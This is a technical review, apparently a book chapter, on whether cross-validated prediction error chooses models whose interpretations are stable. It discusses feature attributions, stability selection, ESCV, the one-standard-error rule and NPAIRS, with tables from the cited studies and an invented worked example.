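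Two models can be equally accurate without being equivalent. In *Analyses and interpretation of whole-genome gene expression from formalin-fixed paraffin-embedded tissue* (2010), a list of 51 genes from an earlier study shared only four genes with the researchers' own list, but still classified 39 of their 51 samples correctly. Two models that each classify 80% of patients correctly can disagree on up to 40% of them, in which case their genes carry different information. Chak and Anderson do not report whether their networks made the same predictions for the same patients. In Bensmail's study, pairs of models from opposite ends of the penalty range agreed on 99% of samples.

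Strong correlation can also make genes look equivalent when they are not. Suppose that only one of two genes affects an outcome, that the genes have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and that the outcome includes noise of variance 1. A model that uses the wrong gene has an expected squared error only 2% higher. In a test set of 150 patients, chance alone can shift the difference between the models by about that much. A large enough study would tell the genes apart, but a small one would find two gene lists that seem equally good.

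Bensmail's experiments suggest that correlation between genes causes much of the change in attributions when the penalty changes. When Bensmail replaced the 1,000 genes with 50 or 100 principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of genes that capture most of the variation in the data, the average similarity of attributions rose from 0.93 to 0.99. Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The replacement also discards information and leaves far fewer inputs to compare, so this evidence is not decisive.

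The variation along the penalty range does not fit the first view well. Within one split, the models differ only because the analyst changed the penalty, so averaging has no random error to cancel. An average over several penalties combines their results in proportions that depend on the choice of grid. For these models, publishing the gene lists from both ends of the range, along with the genes common to the whole range, would be more informative. For the radiation workflow, where the refits overlap so little, it is better to collect data from more patients before publishing any list.

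## Whether cross-validated prediction can choose a model worth interpreting

Analysts often interpret the model whose settings gave the lowest cross-validated error. This is a sensible start, because a model that predicts new data badly reveals little about the process that produced them. Molnar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated target, $X_1^2+X_2-5X_1X_2$ plus noise. They fitted three models and drew each one's partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. A linear regression had a high error on both training and test data, and its plots were straight lines even where the true curve bends. A random forest had jagged curves, and its low training error hid overfitting that showed in a much higher test error. A support vector machine had a low error on both, and its curves came closest to the truth.

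In another of their simulations, the target was independent of all 20 features, but a boosted-tree model overfitted the small training set, and SHAP gave several features clear importance. Shuffling each feature in the test data barely changed the error, which showed that none of them helped predict new cases.

### What low prediction error guarantees

Turney, in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Error*, connects prediction error with a form of stability. Suppose an experimenter measures the output at the same $n$ inputs twice, and noise makes the two sets of outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, differ. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the predictions at those inputs from models fitted to $y_1$ and $y_2$. Then

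$$m_2-y_1=(m_1-y_1)+(m_2-m_1).$$

The left-hand side is the second model's error on the first set of outputs. On average it is as large as the first model's error on the second set, because the two sets are interchangeable. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

$$\mathbb E\lVert m_1-y_2\rVert\le\mathbb E\lVert m_1-y_1\rVert+\mathbb E\lVert m_2-m_1\rVert.$$

Expected test error is therefore at most the expected training error plus a term that Turney calls instability.

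Linear regression shows how the two terms trade off. With 100 examples, noise of variance 1 and 10 inputs that include all the relevant ones, the root-mean-square training error is 9.5, the instability 4.5 and the test error 10.5. Adding 40 irrelevant inputs lowers the training error to 7.1 but raises the instability to 10 and the test error to 12.2.

Applied in reverse, the same argument shows that instability is at most the test error plus the training error, so a procedure that predicts well must make similar predictions when refitted. But Turney's instability measures only changes in predictions, and interpretations can change without them. In the example of two identical inputs, training error, test error and instability are all zero, yet the seed determines which input ranks higher. Turney also assumes that the training and test inputs are the same, and notes that this may underestimate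 the error on new inputs.

### A flexible model with a known answer

Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, tested directly whether the model that predicts best also gives the right interpretation. They modelled the electrical spikes of nerve cells, with a spiking rate that depends on a hidden variable. This variable moves like a ball on a landscape while random forces push it. Valleys are states in which the activity tends to stay, so a landscape with one valley and one with two are different theories of what the cells do.

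Although this model is not a neural network, it is similarly flexible, because the landscape can be any continuous curve and gradient descent finds its shape. But the fitted curve is itself the interpretation, so Genkin and Engel could generate artificial spikes from a known landscape and compare the fitted landscape with the original.

The true valleys appeared first. As training continued, the landscape developed extra features that fitted chance patterns in the spikes. These features differed between samples and did not appear when the researchers drew new data at every training step. The held-out likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts unseen spikes, rose quickly and then stayed on a long plateau. Models along the plateau had different landscapes but predicted almost equally well. Even the overfitted models generated spike trains with almost the same basic statistics as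 the real spike trains.

Genkin and Engel then selected the model with the best held-out likelihood, and repeated the experiment on many samples. The selected landscape was sometimes close to the true one and sometimes had spurious features. Common forms of regularisation did not solve this problem. More data made it less frequent, but the problem remained substantial at realistic sample sizes.

Noise in the held-out data can make a rival model score better than the correct one. Suppose the correct model's loss is on average 0.001 lower per example than the rival's, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across examples. With 400 held-out examples, the rival scores better about 34% of the time. With 10,000, this falls to about 2%.

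Their remedy compares models fitted to different samples:

1. Split the data into two halves and train a model on each, saving the landscape at every step.
2. Measure each landscape's complexity by how much structure it imposes on the hidden variable's movements (formally, the negative entropy of its paths).
3. Pair landscapes of equal complexity from the two halves.
4. Find the complexity at which the pairs stop agreeing, and interpret the landscape just before that point.

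Pairing by training step would not work because the same feature can appear at different steps in different samples. In the simulations, the landscapes overlapped closely up to the true complexity and diverged beyond it. Those at the true complexity closely matched the true landscape.

Genkin and Engel applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where activity switches between vigorous and faint spiking. Earlier modelling had not settled whether the cells fluctuate around one state or jump between two. The models with the best held-out likelihood differed between halves of the data, but those at the complexity boundary matched across both halves and across recording channels, and had two valleys. This is good evidence that the two valleys are not chance patterns in one half of the spikes, but weaker evidence that the brain has two such states, since both halves share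 the same recording conditions and modelling assumptions.

They found similar plateaus in held-out performance for artificial neural networks, and the same danger of picking a model by chance. But they could not check whether interpretations of the networks were right, and they say that suitable measures of a network's complexity have yet to be developed. In *How to figure out what you don't know*, published by their laboratory, Michalowski also cautions that the approach may not work in every situation.

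### Whether accurate methods are also stable

Gan and colleagues made a much broader comparison, fitting linear models, tree-based models and neural networks to many tabular datasets. They repeated each analysis on 100 random splits into training and test data, and measured how well the lists of important features agreed. Within most datasets, the more accurate methods did not give more stable lists, and only two datasets showed a significant association between accuracy and stability. One of these, a study of vitamin production with 71 samples and 4,088 genes, showed the association because the neural networks scored close to zero on both measures.

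In the DNase dataset, shuffling features in a random forest gave feature lists with an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. Across datasets, Gan and colleagues found no method that was significantly more stable on those where it was more accurate.

Accuracy and stability may still be related despite these results. Most methods had similar accuracy on a given dataset, so a link would have been hard to detect. The study also compared whole methods, whereas cross-validation is usually used to choose the strength of weight decay or noise within one network. The vitamin data do support the claim that an interpretation of a very poor predictor is likely to be unstable.

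### How uncertain the score is

A cross-validated score can also misestimate how well a model predicts new data. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) measured the gap between cross-validated accuracy and accuracy on independent data in brain imaging. In studies of typical size, the estimate had about a 5% chance of being at least 10 percentage points too high, and the same chance of being at least 10 points too low. Even under ideal conditions, a classifier that is right 75% of the time will score between 68% and 82% in nine out of ten tests on 100 independent examples. The median sample size among the 642 studies Varoquaux collected was 89.

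Searching over many analyses makes the problem worse. Varoquaux altered the labels of a brain-imaging dataset so that no method should do better than 50%, and ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 recording sessions, the best variant scored 52%. With four sessions, one variant reached 71% by chance, so an analyst who interpreted that model would be interpreting noise.

Error bars computed from the folds understate this uncertainty. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the fold errors are independent, but they are not, because each example is used for both training and testing. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, give an example with 90 cases and 1,000 features, in which intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. They propose nested cross-validation,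 which repeatedly splits the training data again to estimate the variance better.

Bates and colleagues also show that cross-validation estimates the average error of models that the same procedure would fit to other datasets of the same size, and gives little information about the particular model fitted to the data at hand. For ordinary linear regression with Gaussian noise, they prove that, once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validated estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's own error. Cross-validation is therefore better suited to choosing a training procedure, such as a strength of weight decay, than to assessing the model from one training run.

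Comparing two settings is easier than estimating either one's error, because both are tested on the same examples. If each error estimate has a standard error of 0.010 and the two estimates correlate at 0.9, their difference has a standard error of about 0.0045. Two settings with overlapping error bars may therefore still differ reliably.

### The one-standard-error rule

The best-known departure from minimum error gives up a little accuracy for simplicity:

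1. Compute each setting's average error over the K folds.
2. Find the lowest average, and estimate its standard error from the spread of that setting's fold errors.
3. Add the two to get a threshold.
4. Choose the strongest penalty whose average error does not exceed the threshold.

According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), Breiman and colleagues used the rule for regression trees in 1984 and reported that it made the trees less unstable. The paper adds that finding the true set of variables requires a larger penalty than predicting well does. Another reason for the rule, according to *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression* (2019), is that the error curve is only an estimate, so its exact minimum does not deserve much weight.

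Most tests of the rule use the Lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects variables. In a simulation from *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the rule selected half as many variables as choosing the penalty with the lowest error did, and its selections matched the true variables better. However, the amount of extra penalty was rather arbitrary, equivalent to tuning the model as if only about 23% of the data were available for training.

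The rule can also choose too simple a model. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) uses cross-validation to decide how many resonances, or peaks, a set of nuclear measurements contains. The original rule gave far too few, but a modified rule that allows for the correlation between models tested on the same data came close to the true number. Chen and Yang (2021) emphasise in *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* that the rule's reliability depends on how accurately the standard error is estimated.

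The rule does not measure stability. It assumes that the simpler model is more stable, but for a network with both weight decay and input noise, it is unclear which setting is simpler.

### Measuring the stability of predictions

Lim and Yu (2013), in *Estimation Stability with Cross Validation (ESCV)*, add a measure of stability that costs almost nothing extra, because it uses the models that cross-validation has already fitted:

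1. Leave out each of the V folds in turn and fit a model at every penalty strength $\lambda$.
2. Use each of the V models to predict all the examples, giving vectors $\hat Y_1,\dots,\hat Y_V$ with average $\bar Y$.
3. Compute
$$ES(\lambda)=\frac{\frac1V\sum_k\lVert\hat Y_k-\bar Y\rVert^2}{\lVert\bar Y\rVert^2}.$$
4. Among penalties at least as strong as the one with minimum cross-validated error, find the local minima of $ES$ and choose the lowest.

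The denominator prevents shrinkage alone from counting as stability. If a stronger penalty halves every prediction, the numerator and denominator both fall to a quarter of their previous values, and $ES$ stays the same. Lim and Yu warn that an estimate that never changes is perfectly stable but meaningless. They look for a local minimum of $ES$ because, as the penalty weakens, the fitted models should first diverge, then converge near the right penalty, and diverge again as they overfit.

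They tested the method on simulated data with 100 examples and 300 variables, 10 of which affected the outcome. The table gives results for one noise level. The F-measure combines the share of selected variables that affect the outcome with the share of those 10 variables that were selected, and a perfect selection scores 1. Each cell gives the result for minimum-error cross-validation, then for ESCV.

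| Correlation between variables | Prediction error | Variables selected | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 → 1.03 | 46.9 → 26.3 | 0.34 → 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 41.7 → 33.7 | 0.38 → 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 40.3 → 35.5 | 0.38 → 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 30.2 → 29.6 | 0.30 → 0.30 |

ESCV selected fewer irrelevant variables than cross-validation, usually with little loss of accuracy. But the benefit shrank as the correlation between variables rose, and had disappeared at 0.9, where interpretations are least secure. Even in the best case, at least 16 of the roughly 26 variables ESCV selected were irrelevant. On brain responses to photographs, ESCV predicted about as well as cross-validation with models less than half the size.

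Lim and Yu, like Turney, measure the stability of predictions. They chose not to measure the stability of weights because the weights of correlated variables change too much between a handful of folds to give a usable measure. Their method, ESCV, therefore cannot distinguish between two models that make the same predictions from different variables, as many gene models do.

### Counting how often a variable recurs

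Stability selection works on the variables themselves. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, describe it as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the examples, without replacement.
2. Fit a Lasso, or another method that selects variables, at every penalty in a chosen range.
3. Repeat with new halves. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) considers 100 repeats enough in most situations.
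4. For each variable and penalty, compute the share of halves in which the variable was selected.
5. Keep every variable whose share reaches a threshold $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9, at one or more penalties.

The result is a list of variables and not a single fitted model, and no step uses prediction error. In its place the method has a limit on false selections. If $p$ is the number of variables and $q$ the average number selected from one half over the whole range of penalties, the expected number of false selections is at most

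$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

With 4,088 genes, the limit stays below one false gene as long as $q$ is at most 57 for a threshold of 0.9, or 28 for a threshold of 0.6. The proof assumes that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected, which is seldom true of correlated genes. In *Variable selection with error control*, Shah and Samworth (2011) draw the halves in pairs whose two halves share no examples, and show that the limit then holds for any number of pairs.

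Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They kept six genes intact and shuffled the other 4,082 between samples, so that any link between a shuffled gene and vitamin production was accidental. The Lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, included 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all intact, and a version that also randomises the penalties ranked all six intact genes above every shuffled gene. But the shuffling made the task easier than a real study, because it broke the correlations between the six genes and the rest.

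Near-duplicates are a problem here too. If the Lasso selects one of two almost identical genes in each half, both may appear about 50% of the time and miss a threshold of 60%. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often at least one member of a group is selected instead. A neural network rarely ignores an input completely, so the analyst must also decide what counts as selected. An input could count when it enters the top 10, for example.

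### Plotting prediction against reproducibility

Brain-imaging researchers often need a map of the regions that distinguish two tasks, and not just a good classifier. Strother, Oder and colleagues (2010), in *The NPAIRS Computational Statistics Framework for Data Analysis in Neuroimaging*, therefore score the two separately:

1. Divide the subjects at random into two halves and train a classifier on each.
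2. Use each classifier on the other half's scans, and record the average probability $p$ that it gives to the correct task.
3. Correlate the two classifiers' brain maps. This correlation, $r$, is the reproducibility.
4. Repeat for many random divisions and take the average or median of $p$ and $r$.
5. Do this for every setting, plot the results, and choose the setting nearest to the perfect score, $p=r=1$.

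Their experiments varied the number of principal components given to the classifier. With few components, adding more improved both prediction and reproducibility. Beyond a certain number, prediction kept improving slowly while reproducibility fell quickly. The table shows the best number of components for each score, in data from ten young adults performing four memory tasks.

| Task | Best for reproducibility | Best for prediction |
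|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 76 |
| 3 | 24 | 66 |
| 4 | 12 | 64 |
| 5 | 12 | 108 |

Choosing a model by prediction alone led to three to nine times as many components as choosing by reproducibility. Strother and colleagues found that the models with the best prediction also produced maps with fewer clearly active points. The setting closest to perfect prediction and perfect reproducibility was often close to the most reproducible one.

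This is the clearest evidence that tuning for prediction can make an interpretation less reproducible. However, the classifiers are linear, and the halves contain different people, so $r$ reflects differences between subjects as well as unstable fitting. One could apply the same procedure to a network, varying weight decay or input noise, and train with a second seed on each half to separate subject differences from unstable fitting.

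### Choosing networks by their attributions

*Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* describes a method designed for deep networks that requires no retraining. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues proposed it in 2022, reasoning that real DNA motifs should recur in the attribution maps of many sequences while noise should not. Their simpler measure has four steps:

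1. Discard networks that predict poorly.
2. In every attribution map, mark the highest-scoring tenth of positions, with two extra letters after each marked stretch.
3. Count how often each six-letter string occurs in the marked stretches, and how often it occurs in the sequences as a whole.
4. Compute the relative entropy between the two distributions. It is zero if they are identical, and high if a few strings dominate the marked stretches.

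A second measure averages attributions over three neighbouring letters and tests whether the resulting patterns form tight clusters.

They trained 390 networks on artificial DNA with planted motifs and kept the 327 with a test AUROC of at least 0.97. As in other planted-motif studies, test scores did not track the quality of the attributions. They measured quality by dividing the average attribution at planted motifs by the average of the ten highest attributions elsewhere. The table gives averages for networks with batch normalisation and exponential units in the first layer. Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples, and the spectral penalty limits how much each layer can amplify its input.

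| Training | Test AUROC | String measure | Cluster measure | Attribution quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | 0.981 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 2.98 |
| Noise at a random layer | 0.976 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 2.79 |
| Mixup | 0.976 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 2.46 |
| Standard | 0.974 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 2.45 |
| Manifold mixup | 0.982 | 1.22 | 0.83 | 2.06 |
| Spectral penalty | 0.978 | 1.25 | 0.84 | 2.04 |

Input noise gave the best attributions, but none of the three criteria would have selected it. Both consistency measures rank these six groups roughly in reverse order of quality. The measures do better at coarser distinctions. The cluster measure clearly separates exponential networks from ReLU networks, whose attributions were usually worse. The string measure was lowest for adversarially trained networks, which had the worst attributions for each type of unit. That result conflicts with the protein and image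 experiments, where adversarial training did best. Majdandzic and colleagues claim only that the measures capture general trends. The averages support using them to reject bad networks, but not to pick the best one.

The researchers compared 26 published networks on real measurements of DNA accessibility. The best predictor had a correlation of 0.69 with the measurements and a cluster score of 0.26, while another network had a lower correlation (0.60) but a higher cluster score (0.53). The more consistent maps showed known motifs more clearly, but the researchers judged this by eye.

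The measures compare one network's maps across many sequences, so they do not test whether interpretations are stable across retraining. Two training runs could each produce perfectly consistent maps but highlight different motifs. Majdandzic and colleagues also warn that the measures favour a network that has learned a few motifs well over one that has learned more motifs.

### How the rules choose differently

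In an invented example, a network sorts 1,600 cases into two equally common classes using 50 inputs. The last column gives the average overlap between the top-10 input lists of networks retrained with new seeds. Two random lists would have an average overlap of 0.20.

| Setting | Weight decay | Input noise $\sigma$ | Held-out error | Standard error | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.010 | 0.35 |
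| B | 0.001 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.010 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.206 | 0.010 | 0.68 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.215 | 0.010 | 0.76 |
| F | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.011 | 0.85 |
| G | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.480 | 0.012 | 0.98 |

B has the lowest error, but its top-10 lists share only about four inputs. The one-standard-error rule chooses the simplest model within a threshold, here 0.210, which admits B, C and D. The simplest is C if that means the most weight decay, or D if it means the most noise. Choosing the model with the highest overlap below the threshold also gives D, without defining simplicity. If the standard error is too small by the factor of 1.6 that Bates and colleagues found in their example, the threshold rises to 0.216 and choosing the highest overlap gives E.

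Strother and colleagues' rule, applied to accuracy and overlap, selects F, which is closest to the perfect score at a distance of 0.28. Overlap alone selects G, which is barely better than guessing. But the distance rule still ranks G (0.48) ahead of B (0.61), although B predicts far better. Fixing a limit on the acceptable error in advance prevents this. ESCV and stability selection can't be applied from the table alone, because they need the predictions from each fold and the variables selected from each half of the data.

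### Stable because the penalty is too strong

Setting G is easy to reject, but an over-penalised model can pass a test of prediction. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 have true weights of 1 and 0.2, and the target includes noise of variance 1. A Lasso penalty that lowers each weight by up to 0.3 gives weights of 0.7 and 0. Ignoring errors in estimating the weights, the mean squared error rises from 1.00 to 1.13. With 100 examples, its standard error is about 0.14, so the penalised model passes the one-standard-error rule. About 84% of refits to new samples of that size will leave out the second input. The interpretation is simple and fairly stable, but it usually omits a real effect. With 10,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.014 and the model fails the rule.

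Genkin and Engel's simulations had the same problem. Landscapes simpler than the truth also agreed between samples, so the most stable landscape would have been too simple. Their method avoids this by choosing the most complex landscape on which the samples still agree. An analyst tuning a network could similarly start with a strong penalty and weaken it until agreement between retrained networks begins to fall. The analyst could then plant a weak signal in the data to check whether the chosen penalty still erases real effects.

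Choosing the setting with the highest measured overlap also overstates its true overlap, just as choosing the setting with the lowest error overstates accuracy. If seven settings all have a true overlap of 0.70 and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest measurement will average about 0.77. Training a few more networks at the chosen setting, with seeds not used in the choice, gives an unbiased estimate of retraining stability.
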